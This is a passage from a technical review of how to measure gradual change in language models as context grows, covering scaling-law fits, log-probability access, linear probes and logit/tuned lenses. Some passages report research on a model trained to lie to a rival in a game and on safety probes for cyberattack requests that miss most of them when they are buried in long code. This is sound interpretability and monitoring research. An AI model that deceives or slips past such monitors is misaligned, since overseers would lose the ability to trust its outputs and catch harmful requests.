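The Bayesian law and the power law are hard to tell apart in practice. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* first compared them on small transformers trained on artificial data, measuring the typical error as a share of the average probability. When fitted to all the points, the Bayesian law had an error of 2.8% and the power law 2.7%. When fitted to the first 5% of the points and tested on the rest, the Bayesian law did better, with 4.9% against 6.2%. This second test measures how well each law predicts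 longer contexts from shorter ones, which the belief dynamics experiments did not test.

On seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, all four curves in the comparison had average errors of about 16% to 17%, and most differences were not statistically significant, so the researchers do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. They did find the fitted numbers informative. The version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions had lower priors for undesirable personas than the base version, but with enough examples the probability of the persona still approached its ceiling. A test without examples would have shown only the lower prior.

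Researchers still use power laws outside language. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) fits a straight line to the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of the number of examples. In one of its experiments, the error falls by 5.9% each time the number of examples doubles. The fit has to leave out the case with no examples, because zero has no logarithm, so it cannot describe the effect of the first example.

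### Comparing a model with an ideal predictor

A fitted curve describes how the probabilities change, but not whether they change as much as the evidence warrants. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this with an artificial task in which the right amount of change is known. The task has 16 numbered inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and noise flips 8% of the labels. Under a threshold rule, the label is 1 from a certain input upwards. Under an interval rule, it returns to 0 above an upper limit.

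The researchers wrote pairs of histories that fitted every threshold rule equally well. In one history of each pair, the labels that broke the threshold rule were placed where an interval could explain them, and in the other they were not. They then asked for the label of an input on which the two kinds of rule disagree, and calculated

κ = (difference in the model's log-odds between the two histories) / (same difference for an ideal Bayesian predictor)

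If the ideal predictor's log-odds differs by 4 and the model's by 1, κ is 0.25.

Across 14 versions of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, κ was between 0.09 and 0.43 when three inputs broke the threshold rule. For ideal predictors it was above 0.80, even if they initially gave interval rules a probability of only 0.5%. A low initial probability for interval rules therefore doesn't explain the models' weak response. The models also changed their predictions for inputs that the interval rule did not affect, which could happen if they detected that the threshold rule had failed but did not identify the interval rule.

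In a related test, the models could pay to use a richer set of rules. At the points where paying was the best choice, their label predictions had moved towards the interval rule 53% to 65% of the time. Ten of the 13 models never paid at any of these points. Anyone who recorded only the choices would have concluded that those ten had not responded to the evidence.

Such comparisons need a task whose rules the researcher knows completely, so researchers can learn little from them about ordinary conversation. They also need simpler baselines. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* includes a predictor that only repeats the frequencies of earlier outputs, which helps show whether a model is doing more than matching those frequencies.

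### When the probabilities are not available

Researchers who run an open-weight model can read its full probability distribution. The companies behind the most capable models offer much less. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers not to request log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning to "none". That setting is available in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

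Anthropic has never provided log-probabilities for Claude, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Hsiao's *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists them as available for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for 3.0 Pro or 3.1 Pro. A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reports that they are also missing from a newer model, 3.6 Flash.

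Interfaces that return log-probabilities usually return them only for the most probable tokens. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) gives a maximum of 20 tokens for OpenAI and DeepSeek, and Hsiao found a maximum of five for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If the target token isn't on the list, the researcher knows only that it is less probable than every token listed. Log-probabilities would be most useful for rare targets, but those are the most likely to be missing.

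*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) turns the problem into a yes-or-no question and compares the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". It treats the result as weaker evidence than scoring the target directly. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* adds up the probabilities of the valid answers among the top five tokens. If the total is below 0.90, it excludes the case from any analysis that needs the whole distribution.

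If an interface returns only text, researchers can still estimate the Brier score by asking the same question repeatedly. Shao and colleagues give an estimate that needs only two independent answers and is correct on average. In the lower-is-better form, a pair of answers scores 0 if at least one is the target, 1 if both are wrong and different, and 2 if both are wrong and identical. With only two options, two wrong answers must be identical, and this happens with probability (1 − p)², where p is the model's probability of giving the target answer. The average score is therefore 2(1 − p)², which equals the Brier score.

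The estimate is noisy, so a researcher would need about 170 pairs at each context length to separate 1.99 from 1.93 in the running example by two standard errors. Putting the observed frequencies straight into the Brier formula also makes the score too high on average. For a 50–50 question with ten samples, the expected result is 0.55 instead of 0.50.

No comparable estimate exists for the log score. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) samples ten choices per prompt, which is enough to measure a common answer. In the running example, though, ten samples would contain no "Yes" 98% of the time at N = 0 and 83% at N = 20. A frequency of zero gives a log-probability of minus infinity. Adding half a count to each option avoids this, but when no "Yes" appears it gives −3.1 at both lengths, while the true values are −6.0 and −4.0. The frequencies also reflect the model's own probabilities only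 if sampling uses a temperature of 1.

Another substitute is to ask the model how confident it is. Hsiao found that when recent GPT models judged text, the subjectivity of the task affected their stated confidence less than their log-probabilities. That may make stated confidence a good score for judging summaries, but it is a poor replacement for a target's probability in a study of gradual change. The model generates the stated number as text, and that number can stay the same while the underlying probabilities change.

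### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this changes what the answer's probability means. By the time the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the answer usually has a probability close to 0 or 1. To get the probability for the prompt as a whole, a researcher has to average over the different chains of reasoning, r, that the model might have written:

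p(answer | prompt) = Σᵣ p(r | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, r)

Suppose 30% of the chains lead to a probability of 0.99 for "Yes" and the other 70% to a probability of 0.01. The overall probability is 0.30, and its logarithm is −1.19. Averaging the logarithms instead gives −3.23, which corresponds to a probability of 0.04.

For its open-weight reasoning models, *Reading Too Much into Context* generates a new reasoning chain of up to 8,192 tokens for each sample and then draws one of two permitted answers. If the share of chains that end in "Yes" grows steadily with context, the overall probability of "Yes" can rise gradually even though the model is nearly certain of its answer after almost every chain. A log-probability taken after a single chain would show a jump, at a point that depended partly on which chain the model happened to write.

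Switching off a model's reasoning makes its behaviour easier to measure, but may also change that behaviour. Li, Chen and colleagues told models how much they stood to gain by paying for the richer set of rules, and varied the price. Without reasoning, the price barely affected the decisions of 11 of the 13 models. When they let three models reason first, all weighed the price against the gain in nearly the ideal proportion.

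## What does a probe's raw score show that its accuracy hides?

Log-probabilities describe the end of a model's computation. To find out whether anything changes earlier, researchers have to measure the model's internal vectors, most commonly with a linear probe. Like the accuracy of a model's answers, a probe's accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each score falls, so it can stay at 100% while the scores move most of the way to the threshold. The raw score shows that movement, but it is harder to interpret than a log-probability because its meaning depends on the probe's training examples.

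### From a vector to a score

A linear probe multiplies each number in an internal vector by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the vector, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The raw score is called the probe logit. The sigmoid function turns the logit into a probability, and a threshold on the logit turns it into a label. With a threshold of zero, every positive logit means "yes".

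To train a probe, researchers collect vectors with known labels, such as the vectors a model produces for true and false statements. They usually fit w and b by logistic regression, which finds the values that make the known labels most probable. A vector can contain thousands of numbers, so a probe can separate a few hundred training examples perfectly even if their labels are random. Its scores are therefore informative only on new examples.

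In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied vectors from the reasoning that models write before answering. They trained probes to predict whether copying a vector into a prompt that asked for an immediate answer would make the model answer correctly. Because vectors from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, the researchers tested each probe only on chains it had not seen in training. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying worked for only 17% of the vectors, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been 83% accurate. They therefore reported the AUROC, which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen vector that worked higher than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Their Llama probes averaged 0.84, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

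The AUROC needs no threshold, but it depends only on the order of the scores, so it can hide a gradual change too. Suppose a researcher asks whether sound can travel through a vacuum, adds either "No" or "Yes" as the answer, and scores both versions with a probe for factual answers. The margin is the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's score. In this invented example, it falls by 1 with each turn of a conversation, where a turn is one user message and one reply:

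| Turn | Score of correct answer | Score of wrong answer | Margin | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4.0 | −4.0 | +8 | 100% |
| 4 | +2.0 | −2.0 | +4 | 100% |
| 7 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | 100% |
| 9 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1 | 0% |

By turn 7, the margin has moved seven eighths of the way to zero, but accuracy and AUROC have not changed, and both reverse by turn 9.

Accuracy can also change when the margin doesn't. If a conversation lowered both original scores by 5, the correct answer would score −1 and the wrong one −9. The margin would still be 8, but a threshold of zero would label both answers false, and accuracy would drop to 50%.

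An average margin can also hide a reversal on a single question. For ten questions, the average is +1 if every margin is +1, but also if nine margins are +2 and one is −8.

### What makes two scores comparable

A probe logit has no natural unit. Multiplying w and b by ten leaves every predicted label the same but makes every score ten times larger. When a probe separates its training examples perfectly, scaling up its weights always lowers the logistic regression loss, so researchers add a penalty for large weights, whose strength partly determines the size of the scores. If they train a new probe at each context length, a fall in the margin from 8 to 4 may reflect only a difference between the two fits. To compare raw scores across lengths, they have to train the probe once and keep w and b fixed.

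A fixed probe still leaves two ways for the margin to change. The constant b cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, which gives

margin = w·(h⁺ − h⁻) = |w| × |h⁺ − h⁻| × cos θ

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the vectors for the correct and the wrong answer, and θ is the angle between w and the difference h⁺ − h⁻. Suppose that difference becomes 20% longer while the angle grows from 30 to 60 degrees. The vectors for correct and wrong answers are now further apart, yet the margin has fallen by 31%.

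Both kinds of change occur in practice. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared the difference between "true" and "false" vectors with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the passage increased the separation significantly in seven of eight datasets, by up to 34% on the paper's measure. It also changed the direction of the difference vector in every layer, though least in the middle layers.

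Formatting can move scores as well. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that putting a statement into a chat format shifted the scores of a probe trained on plain text. To compare interventions, they rescaled the scores so that the average false statement had a value of 0 and the average true statement a value of 1:

rescaled score = (score − mean of false) / (mean of true − mean of false)

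Raw scores can be rescaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. If the raw averages are −3 and +5, a raw score of +1 becomes 0.5. A researcher studying context length could measure both averages again at each length, using statements unrelated to the conversation. Rescaling with these averages would remove shifts that affect all statements equally, so the results should also include the averages to show those shifts.

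### Scores that reverse during a conversation

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how probe scores move as a conversation gets longer. Its experiments mainly use the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google.

The yes/no questions were balanced so that "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often, which meant a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the word "Yes". Some questions were generic and covered basic science and the model's identity, such as whether it was a large language model. Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

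For each question, they gave the model both possible answers in turn and recorded its vectors at the "Yes" or "No" token. They trained the probe on 90% of the generic questions and kept 10% for testing. Their margin adds up the differences over a whole set of questions:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe logit, q is a question, and a⁺ and a⁻ are its factual and non-factual answers. The margin is a sum over questions, so a set with twice as many questions has twice the margin for the same average separation per question. Comparing sets of different sizes requires dividing each margin by its number of questions.

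In a warm-up experiment, a probe cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to the test questions. The user then announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer, a kind of prompt the probe had not been trained on. The separation shrank substantially. It reversed after two examples, including one in which the model appeared to claim that the Earth is larger than the sun. The separation also reversed for a probe for ethical answers.

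Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally also the factual one. So they trained a new probe on generic questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the factual answer as factual. They used this more robust probe in all their later experiments.

They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written, as though it had. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same in both, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative, so the probe scored the non-factual answers as more factual than the factual ones.

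The model's own answers changed in a similar pattern:

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

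The scores shifted in much the same way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as they could, so the shift did not depend on replaying someone else's words.

The shifts could also go back and forth. In a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores swung each time Gemma changed sides. Another test added a turn to the chakras conversation in which the user asked for a review and the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions recovered partly but did not rise above zero. The margin for generic questions fell, which accuracy alone would not have shown, since the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

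Stories changed the scores much less than conversations did. The scores hardly moved after Gemma had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after a story about a language model becoming conscious. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed reversals similar to those in the 27-billion version, but weaker, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Another model, Qwen3 14B, reproduced the opposite-day result, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly in an empty context, too few to give a reliable baseline for testing it on the conversation.

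These results show that a score can change greatly within a single conversation, but not that it changes before the answer does. The published accuracy figures mostly compare an empty context with a finished conversation, so they can't show at which turn the answers switched. The researchers also took their measurements after supplying an answer, later than the point where the model would choose one. Testing whether the score changes first would require a probe at that earlier point.

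### What a drifting score can mean

The model may now treat a different answer as correct. Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe this as role-playing rather than a change of belief. The argument between two models supports their interpretation, since the scores followed whichever side Gemma was playing. The weak effect of stories also fits, because a story describes a character without making the model speak as one.

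Sturgeon and colleagues found much less movement when a model took on a historical character. They gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 questions and answers about the life of a figure such as Darwin, then scored false statements that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". The scores of these statements rose a little relative to those of other false statements, but their absolute scores stayed close. The relative rise did not occur when the examples were neutral facts of the same length.

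The two findings may be compatible, because the chakras conversation included claims, apparently the model's own, about the topic of the test questions, whereas Darwin's biography might not mention the aether. The models and probes also differed, so testing this explanation would require an experiment that varied only the content of the conversation.

A score can also drift because the probe's direction no longer corresponds to what it did in training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. The true value and the answer the game requires are therefore the same with an ally but opposite with a rival, so a probe trained only on ally cases could be tracking either one.

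Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. In the final layer, a truth probe trained on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, so its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same vectors, so they still contained the truth. A researcher with only the first probe might have concluded that the model had stopped representing it. The comparison is limited because the second probe had about twice as many training examples and may have been reading a copy of the value from the prompt.

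The same ambiguity affects the conversation experiments. In an empty context, the factual answer is usually the one the model would give. Adding opposite-day examples separates the two for one kind of instruction, but not what is factual from what the model's current character would call factual. The reversed scores may therefore mean that the probe was tracking the character's view all along.

Another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues suggests that a direction's effect on behaviour can also change. They trained a different probe on vectors from just before the answer and steered the model along its direction. In an empty context, this made "Yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made "No" more likely, but after the consciousness conversation its effect was much the same as in the empty context.

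A probe's score may change even when the property it measures hasn't. Mehrafarin and Konstas note that a probe's weights don't generally point along the difference between the two classes, because some of them cancel noise. For example, if a vector's first number is the signal plus some noise and its second is the same noise alone, weights of 1 and −1 recover the signal exactly. If a longer context raises only the second number by 3, the score falls by 3, although the signal is the same.

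This is one way a probe can fail on inputs unlike its training data, and context length alone can make inputs different enough for this to happen. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 13.69% of harmful requests in short prompts, but 99.13% of those placed among large amounts of code.

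Averaging explains much of this. If a harmful request of 100 tokens scores +5 per token, adding 900 harmless tokens that score −1 each lowers the average to −0.4. A probe that reads a single token, like the one in the conversation experiments, doesn't have this problem. But a probe that learns how much weight to give each token also missed 87.88% of the harmful requests in long prompts. After training on long prompts, it missed only 1.34%, so the vectors already contained the information it needed.

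A change of subject can have a similar effect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for several kinds of truth and lying each had an AUROC above 0.95 on their own data, but one probe's AUROC fell to about 0.28 on another kind. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most pairs of truth probes trained on different tasks had directions more than 60 degrees apart (a cosine similarity below 0.5). The probe in the chakras experiment was also applied to a subject it had not seen in training. But its margin for chakra questions became negative only during the conversation, so the subject alone can't account for the reversal.

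### Controls that narrow down the explanation

Questions unrelated to the context show whether the probe still works at all. In the two replayed conversations, the margin for these generic questions stayed stable, which rules out a general failure of the probe but not a failure limited to the topic under discussion.

Researchers can check whether a score changed because of the added text's content by substituting unrelated text of the same length. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) scored statements such as "The children are wet" after a relevant sentence about children playing in water, then after an unrelated sentence or random characters. Relevant sentences changed the scores, but irrelevant ones often did too. Adarsh and colleagues found that in the two smaller of their four models, random text often turned the truth direction at least as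 far as a relevant passage did. It is therefore hard to attribute a drift in a score to the content of a conversation without knowing how much drift other text of that length causes.

Training a single probe on examples from many context lengths removes the problem of unfamiliar lengths. Similarly, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that a probe trained on all the domains together worked well on all of them. However, such training favours directions in which the property looks the same everywhere. If the researcher labels the factual answer as factual at every length, the fit tends to avoid the directions along which the scores reverse. A stable score from this probe shows that the facts remain readable, but other things may have changed.

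Researchers can also refit the probe at each context length and compare it with a frozen one. If the frozen probe fails on new examples and the refitted one succeeds, a linear probe can still read the information. If both fail, the model may have lost the information or may encode it in a way that linear probes can't detect.

However, refitting a probe can itself create differences in its scores. Jayabahu ran the secret-value game on Llama-3.1-8B with 14 variants of the instructions and refitted the probe on each variant's conversations with the ally. On conversations with the rival, the refitted probes' AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For the variant with the largest gap, both probes were 100% accurate on new conversations with the ally, but with the rival the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. The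 refitted probe was again trained on ambiguous labels, and this time it learned the other meaning.

Refitting a probe sometimes works better than freezing it. When Gemma-2-9B had to work out the value from a comparison instead of finding it in the prompt, frozen probes fell as low as 0.282, while refitted ones reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both kinds. Refitted probes are most useful when their training examples include cases where the competing meanings give different labels.

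Control tasks test whether a refitted probe has found something in the model's vectors or memorised its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned every word a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network was about as accurate on the real ones, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random ones, so its high accuracy was much weaker evidence of what the vectors contain. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control rewards pure memorisation because it gives each word only one label, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb.

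For measurements along a context, the random labels also have to preserve any link between label and position. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swapped whole sequences of labels between texts, so each position kept the same mix of labels. In one task, probes trained on the real labels were at least 99.97% accurate, while control probes trained on the swapped labels stayed near 50%, which is what position alone would allow.

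This control matters most when the label depends on context length. Suppose a researcher labels vectors from the first turn "before" and those from the twentieth turn "after", then trains a probe to tell them apart. The probe's score could rise smoothly over the turns in between even if the model's representation of the topic never changed, because the probe may have learned only to detect position in the text. A control probe trained with labels swapped between conversations would then do just as well as the real one, which would expose the problem.

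## What do intermediate layers predict while the final answer stays the same?

The logit lens and the tuned lens turn the vector at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next token, so a researcher can read the target's log-probability at every layer. Unlike a probe, they don't require the researcher to choose and label a property first. At a middle layer, the most probable answer sometimes differs from the model's final answer. This can happen even when the context isn't growing, so the difference alone isn't an early sign of change.

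### The logit lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit the logit lens to the blogger nostalgebraist, who introduced it in 2020 with GPT-2. It has three steps:

1. Take the vector h_ℓ that leaves layer ℓ, at the position that predicts the answer.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size.
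3. Multiply by the output matrix W_U to get one logit per token, then apply softmax.

The first two steps and the multiplication give

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W_U · LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

The prediction read from the last layer should match the model's real output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checks this for every prompt, which helps catch mistakes such as normalising twice.

The final vector is h_ℓ plus everything the later layers add, and the logit lens sets those additions to zero. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions get closer to the final prediction fairly steadily from layer to layer.

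Setting the additions to zero doesn't work for every model. If the later layers add nearly the same vector for every input, the output matrix is adapted to that vector, but the lens leaves it out. Early layers may also represent information along different directions from the last layer. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average probabilities differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

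### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ converts the layer's directions into those the last layer uses, and the vector b_ℓ stands in for the average of the missing additions. Training leaves the model's own weights alone and adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the KL divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σᵥ p(v) log[p(v) / q(v)]

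where p is the final layer's distribution, q is the lens's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero only when the two are identical.

The lens is trained to match the model's own predictions, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts that the model hasn't computed. But the same training teaches it to predict the final answer from every layer. If an early vector contains only a cue that usually leads to "No", the lens can learn to predict "No" before the model has computed an answer.

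The choice of lens can therefore change the result considerably. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applies both lenses to a 12-layer model. From the same vectors after the seventh layer, the logit lens's top prediction was correct for 10.8% of tokens and the tuned lens's for 19.0%. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that in early layers, the tuned lens's top predictions are mostly very common tokens, while the logit lens's are mostly rarer ones. When a vector contains little information that the tuned lens can use, the lens predicts a common token, so an early prediction of "the" is weak evidence that the model was about to write it.

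Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens depends on the same information as the model. At one layer of a Pythia model, they removed directions from the vectors one at a time. Directions with a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

### Mapping layers against context

To track changes as the context grows, a researcher can record the target's log-odds in a grid, with a value for every layer at each number of examples, N. The grid should show log-odds rather than only each layer's top answer, because the top answer stays the same until another overtakes it, even if the log-odds are gradually shifting.

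In this invented example, the middle layer is the same in two models, but the final layer is not:

| Examples (N) | Middle layer, both models | Final layer, model A | Final layer, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −6 | −6 |
| 20 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| 40 | +2 | −2 | −6 |
| 60 | +4 | 0 | −6 |

At 40 examples, the middle layer in both models favours "Yes", but the models still print "No". In model A, the middle and final layers both gain 0.1 per example from the start. The middle layer reaches zero 40 examples sooner only because it starts closer to zero, since the later layers subtract 4 whatever the context.

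In model B, the middle layer has moved and the output hasn't. Because additions to the residual stream persist, the later layers must be cancelling the shift, subtracting 4 at first and 10 by the end. This is what late suppression would look like. (Normalisation rescales each layer's vector differently, so real readings subtract this neatly only if the researcher uses the final layer's scale throughout. With a tuned lens, the shift might also lie along a direction that the output matrix doesn't read.)

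A fall between the middle and final layers can have other causes, as in model A, so showing that the context causes suppression requires a comparison with a different context. *Semantic Gravity Wells* compares prompts with and without an instruction not to say a certain word, using a 28-layer model. With the instruction, the word's probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell when the model obeyed, but kept rising when it disobeyed. Without the instruction, the probability rose almost identically in both groups of prompts, so the late fall depended on the instruction.

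Log-odds also can't distinguish a falling target from a rising rival. For that, the researcher has to plot the two logits separately.

Each row of the grid follows one computation through the layers at a fixed context length, so the effect of more context is visible only down a column. Each layer takes input only from the layer below, at the current and earlier positions. What the last layer computes at the tenth example therefore can't reach the middle layers at the twentieth unless the model writes it out as text. A shift in a middle layer has to come from the text itself or from earlier layers.

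### Correct and false examples

Most of this work builds on an experiment in *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023). The researchers gave 11 models up to 40 labelled examples from 14 text-classification datasets, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. The labels were correct in one condition and consistently wrong in another, so that every positive review was labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive". The researchers then used the logit lens to score the answer at every layer.

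They adjusted for a model's general preference for one label. With two labels, for example, they checked whether the correct label's probability was above that label's median probability across the dataset.

In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and false examples. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the two curves separated between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. Accuracy then tended to rise with correct examples and fall with false ones, so removing the later layers improved the answers when the examples were false:

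| Model | False examples, full model | False examples, stopped early | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's gain is clear from these averages. But stopping at other layers beat running the full model on 13 of 16 datasets for GPT2-XL and 14 of 16 for GPT-NeoX.

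Halawi and colleagues traced much of the effect to attention heads. Zeroing only GPT-J's late attention heads raised accuracy with false examples to 47.6%, almost as much as removing the late layers did, while zeroing only the late feedforward networks raised it to 38.0%. They then searched for heads that, at a new item, attend mostly to the labels of earlier items from the same class. These heads resemble the copying heads in induction circuits.

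They used a toy dataset to pick the five highest-scoring heads, then zeroed them. Across the 14 real datasets, this closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and false examples and lowered accuracy with correct examples by 1.3 points. Zeroing five random heads barely helped. On the toy dataset, the chosen heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's, so they may mostly promote a wrong answer even though they appear to suppress the right one.

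About 60% of the gap remained. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some components, or that setting a head to zero may produce vectors unlike those that later layers normally receive.

The results also depend on how the prompt is formatted. In ten of the 15 prompt formats for the film-review task, accuracy with false examples rose and then fell through the layers. In four others it did not, and the remaining format worked poorly even with correct examples.

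The early layers keep giving the answer the model would have given without the false examples, rather than adopting the new pattern before the output does. The false examples take effect in the later layers. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", the early layers no longer did better than chance, which suggests that their correct answers had relied on the meaning of the labels. If a model switches to false labels as its examples accumulate, the lens would show the change in the late layers, with the middle layers lagging behind.

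Halawi and colleagues varied the number of examples mainly when scoring the final output, where the gap in GPT-J grew to 28 points at 40 examples. Their layer curves instead compare kinds of labels. As the share of false labels rose through 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the curves moved smoothly from the all-true curve towards the all-false one. Each curve averages over many prompts, so it could hide sudden changes in single prompts.

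### What later experiments confirmed and revised

With the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues found the same rise and fall in BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens works badly. A similar late change away from the usual answer can be correct, since it can be how a model follows its examples. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) prompts Gemma-2 9B, a 42-layer model, with 16 example sums whose answers are all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. The logit-lens readings began to differ clearly from those for ordinary sums after layer 25, and the ordinary answer's advantage over the answer one higher fell sharply after layer 38.

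*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) used tasks that models can't do without examples, such as working out which arithmetic operation the examples use, and made one of the examples false. Probes could read both the right and the wrong rule in early-to-middle layers, but the logit lens gave both a probability near zero until late in the network. At the layer where the right rule's probability peaked, it was 0.62 with only correct examples. One false example lowered it to 0.52 and raised the wrong rule's probability from 0 to 0.30.

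Stopping at a middle layer wouldn't have helped here, because the right answer couldn't be read from it. The model may still have had a preference at that layer, since a plain logit lens can give near-zero readings for layers it can't decode.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B eight examples all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" almost every time at layers 9 to 11, but never by layer 14. With balanced labels, the share of cases where "dog" ranked higher was also near 100% in the middle layers and ended at 49%.

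Liu concludes that the model works out the correct answer and then overrides it. But these scores cover only items whose correct answer was "dog", so a lens that always favoured "dog" at layers 9 to 11 would also score 100%. Liu argues that any bias in the lens would affect both conditions equally. If so, the comparison between conditions is still valid, but the scores don't establish that the middle layers had identified the animal. The evidence for a late override is stronger, because copying activations at five layers from prompts with balanced labels recovered 89% of the lost probability without using a lens.

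Liu's other results suggest that heads copying a particular false label are only part of the explanation. When the labels were a random mix of five nonsense words, models had no single false label to copy, yet they put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Zeroing the heads that most promoted the false label restored the right answer in GPT-J but not in Pythia-1B.

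Liu also varied how many of the eight labels were "cat". In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on dog descriptions fell from 42% with seven "cat" labels to 0% with eight. A single "dog" label could restore the right answer if it came last but not if it came first, so the 42% may be an average over prompts with the "dog" label in different positions, and the drop may not be a sudden break. The lens readings don't show whether it is, because they compare all-"cat" prompts with balanced ones and skip the counts in between.

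Two studies come closer to showing that middle layers can reflect the context when the output does not. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives models sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process whose outputs depend on an unseen state that changes from step to step, so the true probability of each next token is known. Tuned-lens predictions from early-to-middle layers were closer to these probabilities than the model's final output was.

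*CoRect* (2026) examines conflicts between a prompt and what a model learned in training. In more than 56% of the model's errors, the right answer appeared in at least one layer. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because any plausible answer has dozens of chances to appear in a model with dozens of layers. A useful baseline would be how often an equally plausible wrong answer appears.

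### What a lens can miss

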